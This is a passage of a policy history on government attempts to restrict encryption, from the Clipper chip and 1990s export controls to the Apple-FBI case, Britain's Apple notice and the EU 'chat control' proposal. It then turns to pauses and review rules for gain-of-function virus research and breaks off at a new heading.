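The key that unscrambles an encrypted message is a secret number. Someone without it can try every possible key, and each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key's length doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, largely controlled cryptography in the United States. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, reports that the most advanced methods were secret and served soldiers, diplomats and spies. Two people had to share a key before they could communicate secretly. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a way to avoid this. Each person has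 two linked keys and publishes one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. This allowed strangers to communicate secretly, as a shopper and an online store need to do.

Banks were at first the main commercial customers for encryption. Other companies began to want it in the 1980s, when they connected their personal computers into networks, and by the mid-1990s software firms were building it into web browsers and office programs. Yet the National Research Council found that few people anywhere used it, so the wide use that the restrictions threatened was still mostly a prediction.

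Few customers bought a program for its encryption. Companies bought Lotus Notes, for example, to help their staff work together, but it could not have competed without encryption. A software company could therefore lose an entire sale to a foreign buyer who insisted on strong encryption, even though the feature cost little to include.

### The case for government access

Police could tap telephones with a court order and seize records with a warrant, but strong encryption threatened to make both powers useless. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* describes wiretaps as one of the most valuable tools against organised crime because they capture suspects' own words, which usually hold up better in court than an informant's account. The NSA said that it had stopped criminals and terrorists by reading their messages in time. Louis Freeh, the FBI director, told senators that encryption without a spare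 key for investigators "will devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism", according to *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, an archive kept by the privacy group EPIC.

Officials accepted that a drug cartel could write its own software, but argued that even a cartel has to deal with banks and airlines, and that investigators could follow part of its business if those companies used systems the government could open. Criminals had also kept using telephones through decades of wiretaps because telephones were convenient.

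The problem was still small. Freeh testified that the FBI had been unable to help with 5 requests to decrypt intercepted communications in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and publicly defended its policy, told Jarvis and Martin in an interview for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the bureau "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto". But the government was worried about the future, because once millions of people had bought products whose encryption it could not break, it would be too late to redesign them.

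### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House (1993) announced the Clipper chip, a device for scrambling telephone calls. It relied on key escrow, a scheme in which a copy of each encryption key is stored so that the state can read messages with legal authority. The system worked as follows:

1. Every chip had its own permanent key, split into two parts. The White House later named the holders as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes technical standards, and a division of the Treasury. Neither could unlock a call alone.
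2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key.
3. Each chip sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number and the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
4. Police with wiretap authority read the serial number and obtained both parts of that chip's permanent key. They could then unlock the temporary key and listen.

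The scheme was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many devices that the chip would become the standard. AT&T agreed to put it in a telephone. The NSA kept the chip's encryption method secret, but outside experts who examined it judged it far stronger than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which was the usual commercial standard. Of 320 public comments, only two were favourable. Many people did not trust the government to hold the keys, and companies feared it would later make the chip compulsory. FBI documents that EPIC obtained show the bureau did want a mandate.

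In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to keep the encryption while disabling police access. A receiving chip decrypted a message only if its access block had a valid checksum, a short number calculated from other data. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 65,000 attempts on average, or some 42 minutes on the prototype Blaze tested. The receiving chip would accept the false block, but police who unlocked it would find nonsense. The delay made the trick impractical for ordinary phone calls, but not for files or email.

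*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by three advocates of strong encryption, calls this discovery the chip's death blow. It may have been, but the chip was already unpopular, and a longer checksum would have made the attack much harder. The administration gave up the chip but continued to pursue key escrow. In 1995 it proposed that approved private companies hold the keys, and in 1996 it began calling the scheme "key recovery", stressing that a spare key would also help people who had lost their own.

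### Export limits and the key-recovery bargain

American law never limited the encryption that people could use within the United States. The government controlled exports instead, and until the end of 1996 it treated most strong encryption as a munition. According to the National Research Council, the purposes of the controls were to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government learn from licence applications what companies were developing.

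Export controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a program meant supporting both for years. Many companies therefore sold one version, weak enough to export. Netscape made a strong version of its browser that Americans could buy in a box, but far more of them downloaded the weak version because it was easier to get.

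The export limit for mass-market software was 40 bits. The Council's committee found no analytical basis for this number and thought it was probably a political compromise. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. By January 1997 breaking one took three and a half hours.

In late 1996 the administration offered companies a bargain. They could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in key recovery, and had to renew their licences every six months by showing progress. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The main steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) traces, were:

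| Date | What companies could export more easily | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Government check of the product |
| By early 1996 | Stronger products for banks and American-controlled firms abroad | Usually an individual licence |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products | Plan to add key recovery within two years |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery, and stronger ones for favoured industries | One-time review |
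| January 2000 | Retail products of any key length | One-time review |

The last two steps excluded seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

The National Research Council had advised a different course in May 1996. Its committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, concluded that wide use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run" and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. The committee wanted the government to relax export controls gradually without abolishing them, and to experiment with key escrow before promoting it.

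### How the opposition widened

Cryptographers and civil-liberties groups led the public campaign against Clipper. More than three dozen experts, including Diffie and Hellman, signed a letter to the administration in January 1994, and an online petition gathered over 50,000 signatures. Twenty-six of the largest computer companies, among them Apple, IBM and AT&T, had already criticised the plan through their trade association in May 1993.

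The companies mainly contributed money and access to officials. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper began, told Jarvis and Martin that Microsoft lobbied mostly through trade associations it dominated, and that technology companies had long supported civil-liberties groups for business reasons. RSA Data Security, which licensed encryption to other software firms, also called on those firms' lobbyists. The producers had the most to lose and, as Olson would predict, did much of the organising.

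General business groups joined the opposition after the 1996 rules. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications firms, organised a letter asking President Clinton to start again on encryption policy. Its 16 signatories included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Securities Industry Association. Many of their members did not sell encryption software but needed it to protect customers' payments, trade secrets and messages to foreign offices. CCIA itself objected that key recovery was expensive, undermined the security of sensitive information and had little or no existing market.

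Signing on takes little effort, as the 500 members of the CFC alliance showed, so the letter does not prove that retailers would have paid for a campaign. But unlike the CFC users, these businesses had no acceptable substitute that would have led them to leave the coalition. The government offered key recovery as a substitute, and in May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze and Diffie, warned that it would be less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption.

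The administration found some partners. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the delivery firm UPS, founded the Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, which grew to about 60 members. MIT OpenCourseWare's *1995-97* (2005), a course history of the dispute, describes their cooperation as reluctant. They wanted licences for 56-bit products and said they would supply key recovery if customers asked for it, but they opposed any requirement to do so. RSA was a founding member, but in a September 1997 newspaper article its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, compared the policy to handing the government the keys to people's lives.

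More than 100 companies and organisations, some from the Key Recovery Alliance, launched Americans for Computer Privacy on 4 March 1998. Microsoft and America Online joined, as did the National Rifle Association and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America. The last two probably mattered more politically than financially, because they made it harder to dismiss the campaign as a project of software firms and left-wing privacy activists. CCIA (1998), another founding member, said the export rules would lead the country to export jobs instead of encryption.

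### The SAFE bill and the White House reversal

Bob Goodlatte, a Republican congressman from Virginia, first introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in 1996. It would have protected Americans' right to use any encryption, banned compulsory key escrow and relaxed export controls. Five House committees considered it in 1997. The defence and intelligence committees rewrote it to keep or tighten the export controls, and the Intelligence Committee's version also required key recovery inside the United States, which Freeh had just requested. The bill never reached a floor vote.

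Goodlatte tried again in February 1999 and gathered 257 co-sponsors, well over half of the House. CCIA (1999) endorsed the bill, and the Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations committees passed versions that relaxed the controls. The defence and intelligence committees again passed versions that tightened them. All five versions went to the House Rules Committee in July, which took no action.

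A few committees had stopped a House majority from repealing the export controls, much as Jamie Whitten had stopped the FDA from imposing a new restriction on farm antibiotics. But the president could relax them without Congress, and in September 1999 the White House announced that it would do so. The rules of January 2000 let companies sell retail encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to any non-government user outside the seven excluded countries. Sales to foreign governments still required licences, although the administration soon dropped that requirement for the European Union and eight other countries.

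### What the exemptions did to the coalition

Banks received the first large exemption. They could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and usually obtained licences for other messages. The National Research Council thought this sensible because a secure financial system benefits everybody and banks had been the main customers. But online commerce connected banks directly to their customers, and shops and suppliers began to send payment details too. The reason for exempting banks then applied to nearly everyone. The financial industry still spoke out despite the exemption, with securities firms and online bankers both signing the CCIA letter.

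American companies' foreign subsidiaries were another favoured group, but it was hard to decide which companies counted as American. A seller often could not find out in advance whether the government considered a foreign customer to be under American control, and joint ventures made this even less clear. Thieves broke into one multinational's office in China and apparently copied computer files. The export rules had hampered the multinational's plans to encrypt those files because a Chinese company owned the site. Another firm had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, in a case officials had called routine.

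The 1998 exemptions added insurers, health-care organisations and online merchants to the list of favoured sectors. These groups could now trade securely with some partners but not others, so each exemption gave them a reason to want the next. In August 1999 a committee advising the president pointed out that mass-market products are hard to control once companies may export them even to limited sectors, and that recent reforms had neglected individuals. Unlike regulators of asthma inhalers, regulators of encryption had to police whom customers communicated with as well as what they bought.

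The 1996 bargain weakened the opposition more than any list of favoured users did, because it gave producers a reason to cooperate for a while. The coalition did not fully divide until the retail exemption of 2000, which satisfied the computer industry but not the American Civil Liberties Union and other privacy groups. These groups complained that the rules were ambiguous and that a later president could reverse them. They wanted Congress to put the changes into law but had lost their strongest partners.

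### Who obeyed the export rules

Large companies generally complied with the export controls because they had reputations and foreign sales to protect, so the rules had a real effect. In early 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose software with encryption from foreign manufacturers. Specialised foreign encryption products were plentiful, but many were badly designed, and one that the National Research Council reviewed accepted a single-letter password.

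Individuals were harder to control. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He said he would share it only with Americans, but it soon spread around the world. Customs officials opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without giving a reason. PGP was too difficult for most people to use, so it did little to protect ordinary conversations, but a determined criminal could learn it.

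Companies also found legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add its own encryption. In 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, arranged for a Swiss firm to write a version of PGP from specifications printed in a book, because the government did not restrict the export of books. In 1994 the State Department had let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption programs but refused permission for a disk with the same text.

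Karn sued and lost in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also sued, and a federal judge in California ruled that program code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. The government moved encryption to a different set of regulations, and in 1997 the judge struck those down too. An appeals court agreed with her in May 1999. The government was asking for a rehearing when the White House announced its new policy. The 2000 rules exempted program code that authors publish freely, which removed much of the conflict.

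The export limits did more to keep strong encryption from ordinary users than from their main targets. Major powers designed their own systems, and the National Research Council observed that hostile states were also the least likely to respect software copyright. Weak encryption also remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick some web browsers into using old "export-grade" keys, which many websites still accepted, and then steal passwords.

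### Did the argument about lost markets decide it?

Jarvis and Martin argue that industry opposition influenced the outcome of the encryption dispute. They interviewed eleven officials, campaigners, lobbyists and others who had taken part. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the White House working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning also gave industry perhaps the largest role. Companies argued that foreign customers would refuse products that the American government could open and would buy from other countries instead, so American companies would lose sales and the NSA would still be unable to read the messages.

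Nobody knew how large those losses were. The National Research Council could not narrow the plausible size of the affected market beyond a range from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the whole economy would lose $35–96 billion by 2002. Baker complained that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claims, and thought companies might have made escrow acceptable abroad by storing each country's keys in that country. But the claims could persuade officials even if they were inaccurate, and officials had no better figures to counter them.

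Technical failure explains less of the defeat of key escrow. Blaze's discovery of a flaw in Clipper helped to end it in 1994, but the administration pursued other forms of escrow for years afterwards. The cryptographers' warning in 1997 carried more weight because it applied to every form of escrow.

Foreign encryption products mattered mainly as part of the industry's case against the restrictions. A 1997 survey found 656 of them from 29 countries, and a 1999 study found more than 800 from 35. The NSA could reply that many were poor, but it had no good reply when other governments declined to adopt key recovery. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members were mostly rich countries, neither endorsed nor rejected government access to keys, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations. Without an international agreement, American companies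 selling escrowed products would have had to compete with unescrowed foreign ones, which made the industry's warnings about lost sales much more credible.

The court cases are the hardest explanation for the reversal to dismiss. McConnell said that papers for senior officials never presented the lawsuits as relevant to the policy, but Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the rulings were the main cause. Jarvis and Martin set the lawsuits aside partly because the cases were unfinished in late 1997, when they say key escrow ended. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, companies needed key-recovery plans to export 56-bit products until late 1998, and most buyers could not get stronger products without key recovery until January 2000. The period Jarvis and Martin examined therefore leaves out both the appeals court's ruling and the House majority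 for SAFE, which came within months of the reversal.

The industry's argument best explains why officials lost faith in key recovery, but it does not fully explain what happened in 1999. By then the administration faced a possible defeat in court and a bill that most of the House had sponsored, and companies had spent three years pushing to widen each exemption. Breadth of use helped the bill attract sponsors, because almost any member of Congress could name a local business or voter who would benefit from secure communication, but software firms did most of the lobbying.

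## Encryption since 2015: billions of users and renewed demands for access

After the United States loosened its export controls on encryption in January 2000, companies could build strong encryption into ordinary products, and by the mid-2010s it was in phones and messaging apps around the world. Many of these apps use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it carries. Police with a warrant therefore cannot get readable messages from the company, and must either get into one of the devices or make the company change its product.

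WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption in April 2016, when it had about 1 billion users, and it passed 3 billion in 2025. Facebook Messenger, with roughly 1 billion users, made end-to-end encryption the default in December 2023. Apple publishes no figure for iMessage, but it counted 2.35 billion active devices in early 2025. Signal, an app run by a non-profit foundation, probably has tens of millions of users. By 2016, restrictions threatened encryption that people already had on their phones, whereas in the 1990s they had mostly threatened uses that people expected to become common.

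Governments continued to demand access even after encryption came into near-universal use, but they usually asked for something narrower than the Clipper plan for a spare key to everyone's calls. They wanted one phone unlocked, one company's cloud storage kept readable, or messages scanned for one kind of crime.

Governments that demand access to encrypted messages usually cite child sexual abuse. Companies that can see their users' files search for known abuse images and report them. In 2023 Facebook sent about 17.8 million reports to the American clearing house for such material, while WhatsApp, with a similar number of users, sent about 1.4 million. Facebook also carries public posts, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap helps explain why child-protection groups fear encryption.

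### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone. His employer, the county, agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone made users wait longer after repeated wrong guesses, and it may have been set to erase its data after the tenth.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove both protections and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. The phone took about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would have taken about 13 minutes. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

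The FBI said it wanted to open a single phone, but Apple refused, replying that the same software and legal argument would work on others. Apple had the stronger argument, since Manhattan's district attorney said that month that he had 175 locked Apple devices he wanted to open.

Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon backed Apple in court, as did cryptographers and civil-liberties groups. Police associations and some of the victims' families backed the government. Apple had less support among ordinary users. In a Pew Research Center poll that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not.

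The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay. A week later it said that an outside party had opened the phone, and it dropped the case. The FBI had paid that party about $900,000. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the bureau had not consulted all its own specialists before telling the court that it needed Apple.

No court ever decided whether the San Bernardino order was lawful, although a judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar one in a drug case. Two senators drafted a bill that would have made companies decrypt data on a court's order, but they never formally introduced it. Investigators could also pay someone to break into a phone instead of getting Apple's help. This is expensive and works on one device at a time, so it suits a terrorism case much better than a search for abuse images across millions of accounts.

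### The scanning power in Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, lets the communications regulator Ofcom order a service to look for child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. The service must use technology that meets a government-approved standard of accuracy, or try to develop technology that does.

An end-to-end encrypted service could comply only through client-side scanning, in which the app checks content on the user's phone before encrypting it. The app finds known images by comparing each picture with a list of digital fingerprints. Critics object that the same software could search for anything a government added to the list. Apple announced a similar system for photos in 2021 and dropped it in 2022 after security researchers and privacy groups protested.

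The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, the Internet Watch Foundation (which finds abuse images online and gets them removed) and the National Crime Agency all wanted encrypted services to detect abuse. WhatsApp, Signal and dozens of academic security researchers led the opposition. WhatsApp and Signal said they would stop operating in Britain rather than weaken their encryption.

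Most users did not lobby, but the companies' threat gave politicians a reason to think about them. Tens of millions of people would have noticed immediately if they had lost WhatsApp, and an unorganised public is most likely to blame its government when a loss is that obvious.

In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was "technically feasible" and where accredited technology existed. The government kept the power in the bill and denied that its policy had changed. WhatsApp and Signal stayed in the UK. Ofcom began consulting on accuracy standards in December 2024. Two years after the Act passed, Ofcom had not ordered any encrypted service to scan.

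The feasibility condition delayed use of the power but created no exemption. A future government that judged the technology ready could start using the power without asking Parliament to vote on the principle again. If the clause had failed, ministers would have needed a new bill.

### The secret order to Apple

Britain also had an older power without that condition. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to remain able to help investigators. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it. Companies, experts and campaigners had argued publicly over the Online Safety Act for years, but they could not campaign against a notice they did not know about.

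In February 2025, newspapers revealed that the British government had served Apple with a secret notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the keys to a user's backups, photos and notes on the user's own devices. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that Apple withdrew the setting in Britain that month, which seems in effect to have been compliance. iMessages are still end-to-end encrypted there, but an ordinary iCloud backup includes a key to them, so Apple can be made to hand over many of them.

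The most effective opposition came from the United States. President Trump said the demand was like something one would hear about China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. The British government reportedly withdrew the notice and issued another that was believed to cover only British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple went back to court to fight the new notice. Americans gained something like an exemption because their government could bargain for them, while British users had no comparable defender. Apple has never said how many British users had turned the setting on.

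Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, had also filed a complaint in March 2025. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled on both challenges on 19 November 2026. The government had argued that even confirming the notice would harm national security. The judges disagreed, remarking that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They kept its contents secret and have not yet considered whether it is lawful, but are expected to do so in the first half of 2027.

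Apple disputes that the Act can be used to regulate the security features a company offers, and says the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires. The government replies that a judge can authorise the search of a criminal's home, and that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has used for years to help police. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, new British users still could not turn the setting on in late November. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline.

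The company changed a product within weeks of the notice becoming public, while the scanning power remained unused. A company facing an order alone has fewer allies than an industry facing a bill, and it can comply by withdrawing a feature that most of its customers never used.

### The European proposal on child-abuse material

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order online services to search their users' content for abuse material and grooming, meaning adults' attempts to win children's trust in order to abuse them. Opponents call it "chat control". To become law, it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Its treatment of encrypted messages has changed repeatedly:

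| Date | Text | Encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Commission: compulsory scanning under orders | Included |
| November 2023 | Parliament: court orders aimed at suspects | Excluded |
| October 2025 | Danish presidency of the Council: compulsory scanning by high-risk services | Included |
| November 2025 | Council: voluntary scanning only | No duty to scan |
| June 2026 | Provisional agreement in negotiations | No duty to decrypt or give access |
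| Late November 2026 | Irish presidency's leaked proposal | Explicit protection removed from the rules on voluntary scanning |

The compulsory version failed in the Council after Germany came out against the Danish text in October 2025. A law needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, so four governments with more than 35% can block it. Without Germany, which has almost 19%, the remaining supporters could not reach the threshold.

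The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), a note to governments' ambassadors, gives the presidency's reasons for dropping compulsory detection. After 37 meetings of the police working group, the presidency concluded that governments would not agree on it. They were worried about users' rights and cybersecurity, and some doubted that the detection technology was accurate enough. The presidency added a clause asking the Commission to consider bringing the obligation back.

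Security researchers, lawyers' associations and technology companies had all fought the compulsory version. CCIA's *Protecting Children Online* (2025) attributes the change to opposition from civil society and the digital sector. Ordinary people also did more in this dispute than in the others. In 2025 a Danish software engineer built a website that helped visitors email their representatives about the proposal, and some offices received hundreds of messages a day. The site removed much of the time and effort of taking part, which is the obstacle Olson described, although someone still had to build it.

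European police chiefs called in 2024 for action against the spread of end-to-end encryption. A coalition of child-rights groups wanted permanent permission for voluntary scanning and a duty to detect known images, according to Eurochild, one of its members. The American charity Thorn lobbied for the law and also sells detection software, so it had some commercial interest as well as a moral one.

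A Council draft leaked in 2024 would have exempted the professional accounts of intelligence, police and military staff from scanning, along with confidential information such as professional secrets. The exemption would have been hard to apply, because messaging companies don't normally know which of their users are police officers or which messages contain secrets. It also weakened the claim that scanning was safe, since governments wanted to exempt their own staff. The exemption mattered less once governments had given up compulsory scanning.

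The remaining dispute is mostly about messages that companies can already read. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for teenagers, voluntarily scan some of these messages under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. Parliament refused to renew the exemption in March 2026, and it lapsed on 3 April. Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that some companies went on scanning. In July the EU restored the exemption until April 2028.

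The permission expires, so its supporters must win a new vote every few years, as holders of ozone exemptions had to reapply. The Netherlands opposed making it permanent for this reason, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2026). Italy wanted independent checks on the companies and the permission limited to known material. Hungary complained that the voluntary version was too weak.

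Italy's limit matters because software recognises a known image far more reliably than it can judge whether a conversation is grooming. Wide use also makes mass scanning harder to operate, as well as harder to pass into law. If a program wrongly flagged one innocent message in 100,000, it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day on a service that carries 10 billion messages daily.

By late 2026 at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament's negotiators would accept only searches for known material, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. Talks in September ended without a deal on private chats. The Irish presidency then considered bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*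 (Rudl, 2026).

The dispute over encryption also resumed. Meister reported in June that negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the law. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a similar note written ten days later, says that encrypted services are covered but need not decrypt anything or create access. The difference matters because a law that does not require scanning may still permit it. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reports a warning from the German Bar Association that the latest Irish text could allow companies to carry out client-side scanning voluntarily.

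Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the law, reported on 1 December that nearly 600 scientists had signed a letter against the plans (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The next day the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the institutions agreed "without delay" (O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Governments' ambassadors discussed the proposal that day, and negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, although agreement was far from certain. If they fail, the temporary permission, which does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, will continue until April 2028.

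## Gain-of-function research: a narrow practice and a widening definition

Billions of people use encryption, but few laboratories do gain-of-function research. When flu researchers agreed in 2012 to pause the most disputed experiments on bird flu, the 39 who signed represented most of the leading laboratories. No industry depends on this research, and the American government pays for much of it, so officials can stop a project by withholding its grant. If having many users protects a technology, gain-of-function research should be the easiest of the four to restrict.

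Officials restricted gain-of-function research more than once, but until 2025 their rules affected few projects. The Trump administration then adopted a much wider definition, which covered the work of scientists who had never thought of it as gain-of-function research. Many of them objected, and so did some people who had spent years asking for tighter rules.

### Why scientists do this work and what critics fear

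Most gain-of-function research, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin, is uncontroversial. The disputed experiments could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape vaccines and drugs.

Supporters of gain-of-function research want to know which changes would make a virus more dangerous, so that health agencies can watch for them in nature. Their usual example is the H5N1 strain of bird flu, which sometimes infects people but does not spread easily between them. They also hope the results will help companies design vaccines and drugs before an outbreak. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could infect a laboratory worker and start a pandemic, that someone could steal it, or that terrorists could copy published results.

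Experts disagree about the benefits. GAO, Congress's auditor, interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven thought the work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. One sceptic argued that companies develop medicines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there. Seven of the eight saw safety and security risks. GAO found no outbreak definitely traced to this work in the literature it reviewed, although one expert was convinced that the COVID-19 pandemic came from such research.

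Scientists also disagree about substitutes. They can learn a lot from natural strains and weakened viruses, but one report in GAO's review concluded that some knowledge comes only from gain-of-function experiments. A refrigerator maker could replace CFCs by paying a little more for another ingredient, but a laboratory that needs such knowledge loses the project without these experiments, and perhaps the staff who worked on it. Each user therefore has a lot at stake, though there are few of them.

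### The pauses of 2012 and 2014

In 2011 two teams with American funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. The following month 39 researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year.

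The group was small enough, in Olson's terms, for people in it to notice anyone who broke the pause. Members also had reason to fear that governments would act if they did not.

The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing his, much as the State Department had once controlled the export of encryption programs. The US government also issued its first policy on research that others could misuse, which covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment.

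The next dispute followed accidents at American government laboratories in the summer of 2014. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories did not make mistakes.

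That July a group of scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Hundreds of people signed the statement of this Cambridge Working Group, whose best-known member was the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. A rival group, Scientists for Science, formed within weeks and collected more than 200 signatures, including those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. It argued that the work was essential for understanding disease and that laboratories could do it safely under existing rules.

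Both groups consisted mainly of academic researchers, so the dispute was quite different from those over CFCs or encryption. Drug companies had little reason to join, because they did not sell the results and could make most of their products without them. Both sides lobbied with open letters, journal articles and testimony.

The main technical disagreement was about the probability of an accident. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, started from federal records that implied about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. They put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%, which gives

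0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

a year for each laboratory. Even a pandemic that killed only 2 million people, the lowest toll they considered, would then mean an expected 200 to 2,000 deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work. Fouchier replied that they had used average laboratories. His own had extra barriers, vaccinated staff and a supply of antiviral drugs, and with those allowances he calculated that an escape would start an outbreak less than once in a billion years. The true figure is probably between the two, because Fouchier's estimate assumes that the precautions do not fail together, while the other applies a general accident rate to an unusually careful laboratory.

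In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals through the airways. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The White House also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop it voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

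NIH stopped 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS. MERS had begun killing people only two years before the pause, and researchers said they needed altered viruses to test treatments in animals. The exemptions therefore depended on urgency, somewhat like the ozone treaty's essential-use test, but without a public application or annual renewal.

Critics doubted that NIH applied the pause strictly. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that obtained government emails, reported in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an NIH committee considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2016. According to the article, committee members discussed whether the work needed closer scrutiny but let it go ahead without deeper checks.

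### Four referrals in more than seven years

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a permanent framework for reviewing experiments expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogen, one that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful. The pathogen had to be likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness. NIH would refer such a proposal to a department panel, which would weigh the risks and benefits before NIH decided whether to fund it.

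By July 2025 NIH had referred four projects. Three went ahead after researchers changed them or removed parts, and NIH did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the panel recommended changes but found no safer way to answer the same question. Over much of the same period NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by its older policy on misuse.

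Most of those 200 to 300 projects had nothing to do with pandemic viruses, so the comparison overstates the gap. The count of four also leaves out researchers who gave up risky work before a referral. When staff at NIH's infectious disease institute thought a proposal might need departmental review, one option they offered was to drop that part. Still, the staff who ran the grants decided what to refer, and in 2023 GAO recommended that the department standardise its terms for identifying such proposals. The department had not done so by December 2025. The magazine Reason (2025) noted that critics have long argued that none of these policies restricted the most dangerous experiments.

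### The broader proposal of 2023 and the rule of May 2024

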